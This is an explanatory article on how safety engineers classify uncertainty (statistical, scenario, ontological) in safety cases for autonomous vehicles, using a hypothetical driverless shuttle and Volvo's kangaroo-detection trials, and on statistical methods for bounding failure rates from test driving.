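# Statistical, scenario and ontological uncertainty in the safety analysis of autonomous systems

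## What are the three kinds of uncertainty, and why does a safety case need them?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless shuttle, a driverless train or a mobile warehouse robot, senses its surroundings and acts in them with little moment-to-moment human control. Before it carries passengers or works near people, its developers have to show that it is safe enough, even though they have incomplete knowledge of the places where it will run and of how its software will respond there.

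Safety engineers call this shortfall uncertainty, and they use the word broadly. *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety and regulation of automated driving (Burton and McDermid, 2023), adopts a definition that covers "any deviation from the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge" of the system. Every system is uncertain by that definition, so the word alone is no help in deciding what to test. The report therefore also classifies uncertainty by how fully anyone can describe it, using some terms that predate the report.

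*Statistical uncertainty* is uncertainty that "can be expressed in statistical terms", either as a probability distribution or with belief theory, a family of methods for scoring how strongly evidence supports a statement.

Developers can describe *scenario uncertainty* only by listing "plausible states of the system and/or its environment", and they have no statistical basis for saying how likely each state is.

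*Ontological uncertainty* is "complete ignorance of a model about relevant aspects of the system". "Model" here includes both the software's learned picture of a street and the engineers' list of hazards. The model is missing something that matters, and the people who rely on it do not know this, so such gaps are often called unknown unknowns. Burton and McDermid conclude that only measures from outside the system can resolve them, since nothing inside the system reveals the gap.

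### A shuttle with three open questions

Imagine a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town. It detects pedestrians using cameras and a machine-learning model trained on many labelled images of streets.

Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty about a quantity that developers can estimate from data, such as how often the shuttle misses a pedestrian in daylight. They can record thousands of daylight encounters, count the misses and report a rate with a margin of error. The rate may be unwelcome, but more driving will narrow the margin.

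Scenario uncertainty arises when a team knows that a situation could happen but doesn't know how likely it is. For example, everyone on the shuttle team agrees that the shuttle could meet a fire hose lying across the road. But nobody has a useful figure for how often fire crews lay hose across this route, or how often the hose is full of water when the shuttle arrives. The team can put a hose on a test track to learn what the shuttle does, but they still won't know how much weight to give the result in the overall risk.

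And what has nobody on the team thought of? No example can stand here, because whoever supplied one would have thought of it.

The labels describe what someone knows about the street, so they can change even when the street doesn't. If the local fire brigade turned out to have a log of every hose it had laid in the last twenty years, part of the uncertainty about hoses would become statistical.

### What goes into a safety case

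Developers have to deal with all this in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. (Much of the literature uses the wider term "assurance case", which can also cover properties other than safety.) *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) takes its account of the parts of a safety case from an international standard. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property and the uncertainty about it both stay within limits. *Evidence*, such as test results or a formal analysis, supports the claim. The *argument* connects the two with reasoning that an outsider can audit. *Assumptions* are whatever the argument takes for granted, and under the standard they should be explicit.

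For the shuttle, one claim might be that it detects pedestrians in its path at or above a stated rate. The evidence would include the count from the daylight drives. The argument would be the reasoning from those drives to the safety of next year's passengers and passers-by, and it would depend on assumptions, such as that the camera lenses are clean and the footage resembles the real route.

Every such claim holds only inside the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the developers intend the system to operate. The shuttle's ODD might be limited to its one route, a top speed and weather without snow. Narrowing the ODD is often the cheapest safety measure. In *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, a University of York blog post, Burton argues that if developers cannot make a convincing argument for the whole domain, they must restrict it until they can. The risk that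 remains after this and all other measures is the *residual risk*, and the top-level claim of a safety case is that it is tolerable.

Burton and Herd put the core of such a claim for a machine-learning component into a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Here *i* is an input, such as a camera image, and *M(i)* is the trained model's output for it. *A* is the set of assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, *G* is the guarantee the model has to meet (such as locating every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres), and *AC* is the acceptance criterion. In words, among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the ODD, the share that the model handles correctly must meet the acceptance criterion.

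All three kinds of uncertainty can make this inequality fail, but in different places. Statistical uncertainty arises because a test drive samples only some inputs, so the measured share will differ a little from the true one, by an amount that depends on sample size. Scenario uncertainty concerns the weights, which are harder to establish. The probability on the left depends on how often each input occurs, and nobody knows this for fire hoses. Even perfect knowledge of how the shuttle treats a hose would not supply the missing weight. Ontological uncertainty concerns inputs that nobody included in the set and assumptions that nobody wrote into *A* because nobody noticed making them.

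A test report will contain the same percentage in all of these cases. Burton and Herd concede that no one can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. The accuracy of that approximation depends largely on factors the percentage does not reflect, so a safety case that treats all its uncertainty as statistical will overstate what its tests have established.

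### Harm without a fault

Engineers built safety arguments for cars long before this vocabulary became common, but their methods do not suffice for autonomous systems. Those methods belong to functional safety, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (cited in Burton, 2022, *Safety assurance under uncertainty*). Malfunctions come from random hardware errors, such as a failing chip, or from systematic errors in hardware and software, such as a bug. Analysts start from a model of the system, work out what happens if each component fails, and add measures against the dangerous cases. This works well as long as the analysts know what the system consists of and what each part is supposed to do.

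Suppose the shuttle comes round a bend into low sun and fails to detect a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. The camera worked as designed, the network computed the function it had learned, and the brakes would have worked if they had received a command. An analyst who checks the components one by one will find nothing broken. Burton makes the general point in his post for the University of York that failure-free hardware, running a function that meets its specification, can still cause serious hazards.

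A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses this as "safety of the intended functionality", which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies* (ISO, 2022). The insufficiency can be in the specification (nobody specified what the shuttle should do at a fire hose) or in performance (the network is poor at detecting dark coats against dark hedges). It can stay latent for years until a *triggering condition*, in this case the low sun, exposes it.

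Some triggering conditions, such as glare on a camera, are familiar to every developer. Burton and McDermid point out that others consist of complex interactions between states of the environment and the system, which are difficult or impossible to predict. They link unidentified triggering conditions directly to ontological uncertainty, while the standard distinguishes between known and unknown.

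This differs from functional safety only in degree. Component failure rates are statistical too, and a classical analysis can overlook a failure mode. But a brake controller has a short list of inputs and a specification that an engineer can read in full, whereas pedestrian detection in a town has neither. In Burton and McDermid's example, a function that reads traffic signs and warns of the speed limit leaves much less uncertainty than pedestrian recognition for urban automated driving.

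### How far, and where

Burton and McDermid also sort uncertainty into three groups according to where it arises. Readers can easily confuse this grouping with the division into statistical, scenario and ontological uncertainty.

*Specification uncertainty* concerns what the system should do and in what environment: the definition of safe behaviour, the criteria for acceptable risk and the description of the ODD. *Technical uncertainty* concerns how the system will perform, including the limits of its sensors and its reaction to events unlike any in its training. *Assurance uncertainty* concerns whether the safety case's argument is complete and valid, and whether it will stay valid as the surroundings change. Each can add to the others. For example, if engineers can measure the shuttle's detection rate only imprecisely, that technical uncertainty is also a reason to doubt the argument.

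Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an overview by a German research institute, treats the two questions as separate dimensions, "position" and "degree", so each uncertainty has both. (Its list of positions differs, with five entries ranging from the environment to the computing resources.) The miss rate in daylight and the reaction to the hose are both technical, but the first is a statistical uncertainty and the second a scenario uncertainty. Specification uncertainty can also be of either kind. A student with a clicker can count how many people cross the road near the school each hour. The team can describe and debate what the shuttle should do if a police officer waves it onto the pavement, but cannot settle it by counting.

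A manager who knows where an uncertainty arises can tell whether to assign it to the people who write requirements, those who train the network, or those who maintain the safety argument. How fully anyone can describe the uncertainty determines what kind of evidence those people can hope to find. Burton and McDermid build this into their principles for assurance, which ask that a system be *robust* against known sources of technical uncertainty, both statistical and scenario, and *resilient* to triggering conditions that nobody knew about beforehand. A test campaign can support the claim of robustness, but the claim of resilience needs other support because nobody can schedule a test of an unknown condition.

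More testing does not remove a root cause of specification uncertainty, which is the gap between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they manage to specify. Burton and McDermid call this the *semantic gap*, a term they take from earlier work. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from a human to a machine that lacks the human's grasp of context. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to stop for obstacles more than ten centimetres high. A flat hose is lower than that, so the shuttle drives over it, as specified. A human driver would have stopped, because a hose on the road probably means there is a firefighter at the other end. The specification doesn't cover this because nobody ever had to write it down for human drivers.

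### Volvo and the kangaroos

The usual example of an omission comes from Volvo. According to Burton's account for the University of York, the company began testing automated driving in Australia in 2017 with a system that had been trained on animals such as deer and elk and could not handle kangaroos. Told this way, the story makes it sound as if Volvo's engineers had overlooked kangaroos.

Volvo Cars had identified kangaroos as a hazard by 2015 and had figures on how often drivers hit them. That year it announced that a team had travelled to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos for a driver-assistance function that would brake for them. It cited a motorists' association that counted more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year. Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* reports that automated prototypes had been running in the same reserve since the last quarter of 2015.

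The omission seems to have been a smaller, lower-level one in how the cars estimated distance. ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explains that they judged an animal's distance by using the ground as a reference. This works for a moose, but a kangaroo leaves the ground when it hops. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, reported that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-hop and closer again when it landed.

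Simple geometry shows how large such an error could be. Suppose a single camera at height *h* assumes that every animal stands on a flat road. If an animal is at distance *d* with its feet at height *z*, the camera will place it at *d* × *h* / (*h* − *z*). With the camera at 1.4 metres and the feet at 0.7 metres, a kangaroo 30 metres away appears to be 60 metres away. Volvo's system combined a camera with radar, so its actual errors will have been different, but Pickett described an error in the same direction.

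The distance model assumed that animals touch the ground, which is the sort of assumption that nobody writes into a safety case. The hop was an ontological uncertainty relative to the model, which could neither represent an airborne animal nor detect that it was unable to. It was also one for the engineers if none of them had thought about hopping and distance before the trials, but whether anyone had is unclear from the published accounts. Burton and Herd write that ontological uncertainty can be addressed only from an outside perspective with access to other knowledge. Here, that perspective came from people in a nature reserve who watched how the car responded to a real kangaroo.

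Once engineers had seen the omission, it became a scenario they could describe. They could film more kangaroos hopping, vary the height of the hop and, with enough footage, begin to estimate how often the system misjudged the distance. But the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reported that after 18 months of study Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos on the road.

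The shuttle's developers can still use the kangaroo case, even though their town has no kangaroos. The assumption that objects stay on the ground also fails for a skateboarder in mid-jump or a child leaping off a wall.

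## Where do the categories come from, and how do they relate to other classifications?

Burton and McDermid took their three categories from two older schemes. Policy analysts described statistical and scenario uncertainty in 2003, while working on models that inform government decisions. Ontological uncertainty comes from a 2020 conference paper by two engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier. Because the two schemes divide uncertainty differently, a shuttle team will probably have some doubts that fit none of the three categories.

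### Risk and uncertainty in Knight

Histories of the subject usually begin with the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, such as an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire, and "uncertainty" for what they cannot measure, such as the prospects of a business unlike any before it. In his terms, the shuttle's miss rate in daylight is a risk, and the fire hose across its route is an uncertainty.

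Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, argues that uncertainty in Knight's sense can be quantified. People often trace "deep uncertainty" to Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight meant subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something, and hoped to put such numbers on a scientific footing. Cooke adds that people now often invoke deep uncertainty to stop anyone from quantifying uncertainty at all.

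The same disagreement affects the border between statistical and scenario uncertainty. Suppose a fire officer guesses that crews lay hose across the shuttle's route on one day in two hundred. Burton and McDermid count belief theory as a way of expressing statistical uncertainty, so the guess might qualify as statistical. But they also define scenario uncertainty by the absence of any statistical support, and the guess has none. Their definitions don't specify how much support a number needs to count as statistical. The shuttle team could reasonably use the officer's figure to decide what to test first, but refuse to use it in a safety claim until someone has compared it with the brigade's records.

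### Walker's levels

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues wrote *Defining Uncertainty* (2003) for people who build models to advise policymakers. They complained that analysts used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty and the same term for different kinds. Burton and McDermid's general definition of uncertainty comes from this paper.

Walker and colleagues ask three separate questions about any uncertainty. Its *location* is the part of the model where it arises, such as the choice of boundaries, the structure, the inputs or the parameters. Its *nature* is either epistemic, meaning that people lack knowledge, or variability in the thing itself. Its *level* is its place on a scale from complete knowledge to complete ignorance:

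- **Determinism:** people know everything precisely. Nobody reaches this, but it marks one end of the scale.
- **Statistical uncertainty:** people can describe the uncertainty adequately in statistical terms. Measurement error is the obvious example.
- **Scenario uncertainty:** people can describe a range of outcomes, but they don't understand the mechanisms well enough to give any outcome a probability.
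- **Recognised ignorance:** people know neither the mechanisms nor the statistics, and they have only a weak basis even for writing scenarios.
- **Total ignorance:** people do not know that they do not know.

Uncertainty is statistical when analysts can assign likelihoods across a continuous range of outcomes. It becomes scenario uncertainty when they can no longer do so and have to pick out separate possibilities to study without saying how likely each is.

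The level of uncertainty should affect the plan. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with James Schlesinger's contrast between Captain Cook's planning for his voyage round the world and Lewis and Clark's for the unexplored American West. Cook could chart a course years ahead. Lewis and Clark knew they would meet forks in the road but not where or when, so they needed a plan that would work in many situations or that they could easily change.

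They warn that an analyst who considers only statistical uncertainty assumes that the model's relationships are roughly right and that its data represent the circumstances in which people will use it.

Walker and colleagues offer a matrix for applying the scheme, with a row for each location and columns for level and nature. The level columns are statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance, with none for total ignorance. Instead, they recommend that peer reviewers go through the matrix again, because a team may be unaware that its model is incomplete.

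Walker later worked on a numbered version. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog post, summarises a 2010 scale that runs from Level 1 to Level 4, with "a multiplicity of plausible futures" at Level 3. The numbers don't correspond to the older names, so a safety case that cites a level should give its name and definition.

### From policy analysts to software engineers

The scheme reached engineering through self-adaptive systems, programs that monitor themselves and their surroundings and reconfigure themselves when conditions change. *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers in that field classified uncertainty. *Uncertainties in the Modeling of Self-adaptive Systems* (Perez-Palacin and Mirandola, 2014) classifies uncertainty by location, level and nature, with definitions very close to Walker's. *A Classification Framework of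 Uncertainty in Architecture-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi-Hezavehi, Avgeriou and Weyns) draws on 51 earlier studies and adds two dimensions, when an uncertainty emerges and what its source is. It groups the sources into models, adaptation functions, goals, environment, resources and the managed system.

Burton's talk of June 2022 lists five of those six groups, under nearly the same names, as locations of uncertainty. It also lists three levels of uncertainty: statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and "lack of awareness". Burton cites Walker for the definition of uncertainty but gives no source for "lack of awareness". The phrase appeared at least as early as 2000, in *The Five Orders of Ignorance*, Phillip Armour's column for programmers in Communications of the ACM. Needham (2011) summarises Armour's scale. After "lack of ignorance" come "lack of knowledge" (I know what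 I don't know), "lack of awareness" (I don't know that I don't know it) and "lack of process" (I have no efficient way of finding out). Fraunhofer IKS, where Burton worked at the time of the talk, uses a scale that runs from lack of knowledge through lack of awareness to inability to gain awareness. The two scales are similar enough to suggest a common origin, though neither the talk nor the institute's overview documents one.

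The change of field also changed whose ignorance the scale measures. Walker and colleagues were concerned with human analysts. Hezavehi and colleagues point out that in a self-adaptive system, software makes most of the decisions. In 2022, Burton accordingly defined lack of awareness as a condition of the system, which "is not aware that its knowledge is subject to uncertainty".

Researchers are still trying to reconcile the many taxonomies of uncertainty. *Surveying uncertainty representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model for cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and applies it to examples from the car industry.

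### How "lack of awareness" became "ontological"

In January 2023 Burton and McDermid kept the first two levels from the talk and renamed lack of awareness "ontological uncertainty". They credited the definition to Gansch and Adee's *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, but widened it to cover ignorance in the system "including its assurance activities", and so also among the people who write the safety case.

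The wider definition changes how the team should classify the fire hose. If the shuttle's network has no concept of a hose, this is lack of awareness under the 2022 wording, because nothing in the software detects the gap, but scenario uncertainty under the 2023 wording, because the engineers have hoses on their list. The later wording suits a safety case better, since people write safety cases and can act on what they know. But anyone who calls an uncertainty ontological should specify whose model has the gap.

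Gansch and Adee had arrived at the term *ontological uncertainty* differently. They divide uncertainty into *aleatory* (another word for aleatoric), *epistemic* and *ontological*, and explain all three using an imaginary universe with only two planets.

An astronomer could model two planets with Newton's laws or with a table of how often each planet has been observed in each region. The table gives only the probability that a planet is in a given region. This uncertainty is aleatory, and it comes from the choice of a probabilistic model, since Newton's laws would give the same planets exact positions. If the table rests on few observations, its probabilities will be slightly wrong. That error is epistemic, and more observations will reduce it. Suppose the planets then move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet. Until then, the possibility of a third planet was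 an ontological uncertainty.

Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they say that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that a person can tell them apart by how surprising a new observation is. They suggest conditional entropy as a formal measure of surprise. It is the amount of information about the real system that remains unknown to someone who has the model. The measure is well defined, but calculating it requires knowledge of the real system that developers lack in the cases where they would want to use it.

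### Knowing that something is missing

Walker's recognised ignorance disappeared on the way into safety engineering. Burton's talk leaves it out, and Burton and McDermid don't restore it.

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard on an empty road and the team can't find the cause in the logs. The team now knows that something in the street or in the network can make the shuttle stop, but not what it is. This isn't scenario uncertainty, because the team has no list of situations to test, or statistical uncertainty, because one event is too few to estimate a useful rate. It isn't ontological uncertainty either, because the team knows that an explanation is missing.

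The team could add "unexplained stop" to its list of scenarios, but nobody can stage one on a test track. It could class the event as ontological uncertainty, with some reason, because the explanation probably lies outside the team's current models. However, the team can respond to a known gap in ways that it cannot respond to an unknown one. A manager can assign an engineer to investigate the stop, have extra recording equipment fitted, and lower the shuttle's speed on that stretch of road in the meantime.

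It is better recorded in the safety case itself, as a doubt attached to the claim it could undermine. Safety engineers call this a *defeater*. Burton and McDermid's scheme can classify the unexplained stop as assurance uncertainty, but doesn't assign it a degree. Walker and colleagues also divide ignorance into reducible ignorance, which further research might resolve, and irreducible ignorance. If the team has good reason to think that more work would explain the stop, it should do that work. Otherwise it should consider removing that road from the ODD.

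There is also a logical reason to keep recognised ignorance separate. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* explains that one person can coherently claim that another is unaware of a particular thing, but nobody can claim this about their own present state of mind. A team that lists a specific item under "ontological uncertainty" in its own safety case has therefore misclassified it. The item is a scenario if the team can describe it and recognised ignorance otherwise. The team can still state that its models probably omit something, but this is also recognised ignorance.

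### Four schemes side by side

David Lane and Robert Maxfield, who study how businesses innovate, also use the word "ontological" in their classification of three kinds of uncertainty (*Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, 2005). *Truth uncertainty* is doubt about whether a well-defined statement is true. *Semantic uncertainty* is doubt about what a statement means. *Ontological uncertainty* is doubt about what kinds of things exist in the relevant part of the world, how they can interact, and how those interactions will change them. A firm that launches a new technology faces ontological uncertainty because it cannot yet know who its customers and competitors will be.

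None of these writers discusses the shuttle, but their definitions would sort its team's doubts roughly as follows.

| The team's doubt | Burton and McDermid | Walker and colleagues (level) | Gansch and Adee | Lane and Maxfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the shuttle miss a pedestrian in daylight, given thousands of recorded encounters? | Statistical | Statistical | Aleatory for the next encounter; epistemic for the error in the measured rate | Truth |
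| How often will a fire hose lie across the route? | Scenario | Scenario | Epistemic | Truth |
| Why did the shuttle brake on an empty road? | No category | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic | Truth or ontological, depending on the cause |
| Does "pedestrian" include a child on a scooter? | No category | No level | No category | Semantic |
| Something that nobody has thought of | Ontological | Total ignorance | Ontological | Ontological |

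Burton and McDermid would classify the child on the scooter as specification uncertainty, but this category does not determine the degree of uncertainty. The measured miss rate may change once someone defines "pedestrian."

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The table also shows that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not match the divisions in the three-way scheme. Burton and McDermid present the two classifications separately. Readers who take "statistical" to mean random and "scenario" to mean unknown will misclassify many uncertainties.

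Nobody has measured how often fire hoses lie across the route, but somebody could, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Without any figures, it is also scenario uncertainty. If the fire brigade's log showed 40 hoses across the route in 20 years, the estimated rate would be two a year. Assuming that the events are independent and the underlying rate is steady, the standard error of that estimate would be √40 / 20, or about 0.3 a year. The remaining uncertainty about the rate would then be statistical, but still epistemic, because a longer log would reduce it.

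Even if the team knew that the rate was exactly two a year, it could not predict exactly how many hoses the shuttle would meet next year. Under the same assumptions, the number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives about a 14% chance of none and about a 5% chance of five or more. This variation is both aleatoric and statistical. A log four times as long would halve the standard error but would not change the year-to-year variation.

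Randomness can also occur where there are no statistics. For example, teenagers might discover that the shuttle always stops for people and start stepping out in front of it for fun. Walker and colleagues class unpredictable human behaviour as variability, and they note that variability can occur at any level of uncertainty, up to total ignorance. In a town that has never had a driverless shuttle, the team can describe this behaviour and rehearse it with volunteers, but has no data on how often it will happen.

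### Opposite meanings of "ontological"

In the policy literature, "ontological uncertainty" sometimes means almost the reverse of what it means in Burton and McDermid. Walker and colleagues prefer "variability" for uncertainty due to natural variation, but they note that other writers call it "ontic" or "ontological". Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, use "ontological" this way when they describe Walker's scheme as a split between epistemic and ontological uncertainty.

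Both uses of "ontological uncertainty" come from ontology, the philosophical study of what exists. Norton and colleagues mean uncertainty that exists in the world itself, regardless of what anyone knows, while Gansch and Adee mean uncertainty about what exists, because the model may have left something out.

Confusing natural variation with an omission from the model would lead to bad advice. Further research cannot remove natural variation, but engineers can often describe it well with a probability distribution. Nobody can give a distribution for something the model omits, though one good observation can reveal it. If a hydrologist reports having quantified the ontological uncertainty in a flood model, a safety engineer should not infer that anyone has estimated the chance of an unknown hazard.

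### The dispute over Walker's scheme

Norton and colleagues had complaints more serious than those about terminology. The main one was that Walker and colleagues do not connect the classes of uncertainty to methods for analysing them, so an analyst who has classified an uncertainty doesn't know what to do next. They also objected that the scheme takes the modeller's point of view and misses uncertainties that arise before modelling begins, such as how people turn a broad goal into something measurable. Finally, they warned that classification encourages people to assume, often without noticing, that the effects of separate uncertainties simply add up.

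Norton and colleagues object to the scale of levels itself. They argue that if uncertainty is a state of confidence, total ignorance doesn't belong on the same scale as the other levels, because a person can be certain and still be wrong. People who are unaware of a gap in their knowledge may feel no doubt at all.

In *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* (2006), Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues agree that uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another and that analysts need to study how they combine. They reply that their framework had the narrower purpose of helping people from different disciplines notice and communicate uncertainties they might otherwise overlook. Methods could follow from it, and some already had. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had built the framework into guidance that its assessors used regularly, together with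 a checklist and a set of analytical tools. They also reject the charge that the framework leaves out important sources of uncertainty, arguing that its broad definitions can accommodate the examples Norton and colleagues give.

The reply is fair as a defence of the 2003 paper, which did call for further analysis after classification. It is a weaker defence of using the categories in a safety case, where a label has to lead to evidence. Burton and McDermid partly meet the criticism by tying statistical and scenario uncertainty to robustness and ontological uncertainty to resilience. Their specification uncertainty also covers the step from broad goals to measurable criteria. The objection about confidence still stands. A safety case may contain few recorded doubts because the team resolved them or because it never noticed them, and the team's confidence does not show which.

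Krayer von Krauss and colleagues also report that their framework drew widely varying answers when researchers used it to ask experts about the risks of genetically modified crops. It was hard to tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or only about the terms, though asking them to justify their answers helped somewhat. Two assessors who classify the shuttle's fire hose differently should also justify their answers, since they may differ only because one of them knows about the brigade's log.

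## What can test statistics establish about a failure rate?

The shuttle team has counted the pedestrians its system missed on test drives and wants to use that count to support a claim about next year's passengers. Under Burton and Herd's condition, the shuttle is "acceptably safe" if its failure rate, weighted by how often each input occurs in the ODD, stays within the acceptance criterion. The team can only calculate the share of its test inputs that led to a failure, which treats every tested input as equally likely. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated rate and the rate in service the "assurance gap".

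Statistics can bound the part of the gap that comes from limited sampling, as long as the tests fairly sample the conditions the shuttle will meet.

### How far to drive without a collision

Suppose the shuttle has *r* collisions per kilometre on average. It gets through one kilometre without a collision with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* kilometres with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Now set *r* to the highest rate that the acceptance criterion allows. The expression then gives the chance that a shuttle right at the limit completes the whole drive by luck. To keep that chance at or below 1 − *C*, the team has to drive at least

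n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Here *C* is the *confidence level*, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if the team repeated the test many times. A level of 95% limits how often an unacceptable shuttle would pass, but it does not mean that a shuttle which passes is 95% likely to be acceptable.

If the criterion allows one collision in 3.85 million kilometres, the team needs 3.00 × 3.85 million, or about 11.5 million kilometres, without a collision. One shuttle covering 150 kilometres a day would take 210 years.

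*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 contains the same formula in an annex on automatic emergency braking. In the standard's example, the failure is braking for no reason, and its rate must not exceed the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. The calculation assumes that failures follow a Poisson process, occurring independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. A shuttle that fails to detect people at the same badly lit crossing every evening does not meet either condition.

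The distances grow quickly for rarer kinds of harm. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) put the rate for human drivers in Germany in 2019 at no more than one death per 250 million kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous system matches that rate would take about 750 million kilometres without a death. They also estimated the cost of testing the perception software directly on labelled images, adding a margin because people will probably expect machines to be safer than human drivers. Their cheapest case required 1.5 trillion images and €1.16 trillion in labelling, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They acknowledge that several of their inputs are guesses, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, labelling would still cost more than €11 billion.

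Some published test distances are too short for 95% confidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and the average speed at 30 miles per hour, and concludes that a vehicle needs 30 million miles to show that it is as safe as a human. A vehicle with exactly the human rate would average one fatal accident over that distance, but would have about a 37% chance of having none. For 95% confidence, it would have to drive about three times as far without one. The paper's second target, a thousand times safer than a human, requires 30 billion miles by the paper's method and about 90 billion for 95% confidence.

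### What one collision does to the figure

A team can also plan a test that allows some failures. If it allows one, the chance that a shuttle at the limit passes is e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*). Setting this to 5% gives *rn* = 4.74, so the required distance rises from 11.5 to 18.3 million kilometres.

The zero-failure test rejects many shuttles that are safer than required, and the longer test rejects fewer of them. The table shows how often such a shuttle would pass.

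| Collisions allowed | Distance at 95% confidence | Passes if twice as safe as required | Passes if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 18.3 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 24.2 million km | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose its row before testing starts. If it plans for zero collisions, has one, and then decides to drive on to 18.3 million kilometres, it gives an unacceptable shuttle a second chance to pass. A shuttle right at the limit would then have a 7.6% total chance of passing, although the team would still claim 5% in its safety case. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. They rate *sequential testing*, which sets in advance the rules for stopping or continuing, favourably on three of their four criteria.

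In practice, the team would probably want to fix whatever caused the collision. The kilometres already driven would then be evidence about the old software, and testing of the new version would start from zero.

### Learning from near misses

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. One of them, *extreme value theory*, is a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the chance of floods bigger than any on record. For the shuttle, it would estimate how often collisions will happen from near misses, which are fairly common.

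The team might record every encounter in which the shuttle passes within a metre of a pedestrian, along with how far the gap fell short of a metre. A shortfall of a full metre means contact. Under fairly broad conditions, and if the threshold is extreme enough, such shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Multiplying the probability of a one-metre shortfall by the rate of near misses gives an estimated collision rate, even if the shuttle has never hit anyone.

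But the predicted collision rate is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose there are two near misses per thousand kilometres and σ is 0.1 metres. If ξ is 0, the model predicts one collision in 11 million kilometres. If ξ is 0.1, it predicts one in about 500,000 kilometres, and if ξ is −0.1, collisions are impossible. The standard error of ξ is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of near misses. With 200 near misses it would be about 0.07, which is too large to tell these cases apart. With 10,000, which would take five million kilometres of driving, the plausible range would still run from about one collision in 5 million kilometres to one in 35 million, even if σ were known exactly.

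The method also assumes that collisions are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a shuttle that detects pedestrians but sometimes leaves them too little room. It is much less plausible if most collisions will involve a pedestrian whom the cameras never detected, because the shuttle then doesn't try to leave any room. Betschinske and colleagues give extreme value analysis their best mark for how clearly users can quantify the saving, but their marks for its validity range from worst to best.

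### Starting from prior confidence

The zero-failure formula does not use anything the team knew before the drive, so a shuttle needs the same 11.5 million kilometres of testing however carefully it was engineered. Bayesian methods let the team include earlier evidence in a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the team then updates with the test results.

Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and two priors that look equally reasonable can lead to very different conclusions about rare events. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the developers state a target failure rate ε and their prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets it. Of all the priors compatible with that statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the claim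 being assessed.

For a drive with no collisions, it is easy to work out which prior that is. The team is θ confident that the rate is ε or better, so the worst case puts it at exactly ε. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, does the most damage just above the rate *r* that the team wants to claim, since a shuttle that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by driving. To end with confidence *c* that the rate is no higher than *r*, the team therefore needs about

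n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (r − ε)

With the same criterion of one collision in 3.85 million kilometres, a goal ten times stricter, and *c* = 95%, a team with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 3.2 million kilometres without a collision. With 80% prior confidence it needs 6.7 million, and with 50% it needs 12.6 million, which is more than the ordinary test requires. The Bayesian result is a degree of belief about this particular shuttle, whereas the ordinary test's confidence level is not, although most readers take it to be one.

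Under this method, a single collision greatly increases the required distance. Under the prior that is now least favourable, a shuttle that meets its goal is so safe that it would hardly ever have a collision, so the collision is strong evidence that the shuttle does not meet the goal. The team has to set a lower limit on the collision rate the shuttle could conceivably have. With a limit a thousand times below the criterion and 90% prior confidence, one collision raises the required distance from 3.2 to 29.5 million kilometres.

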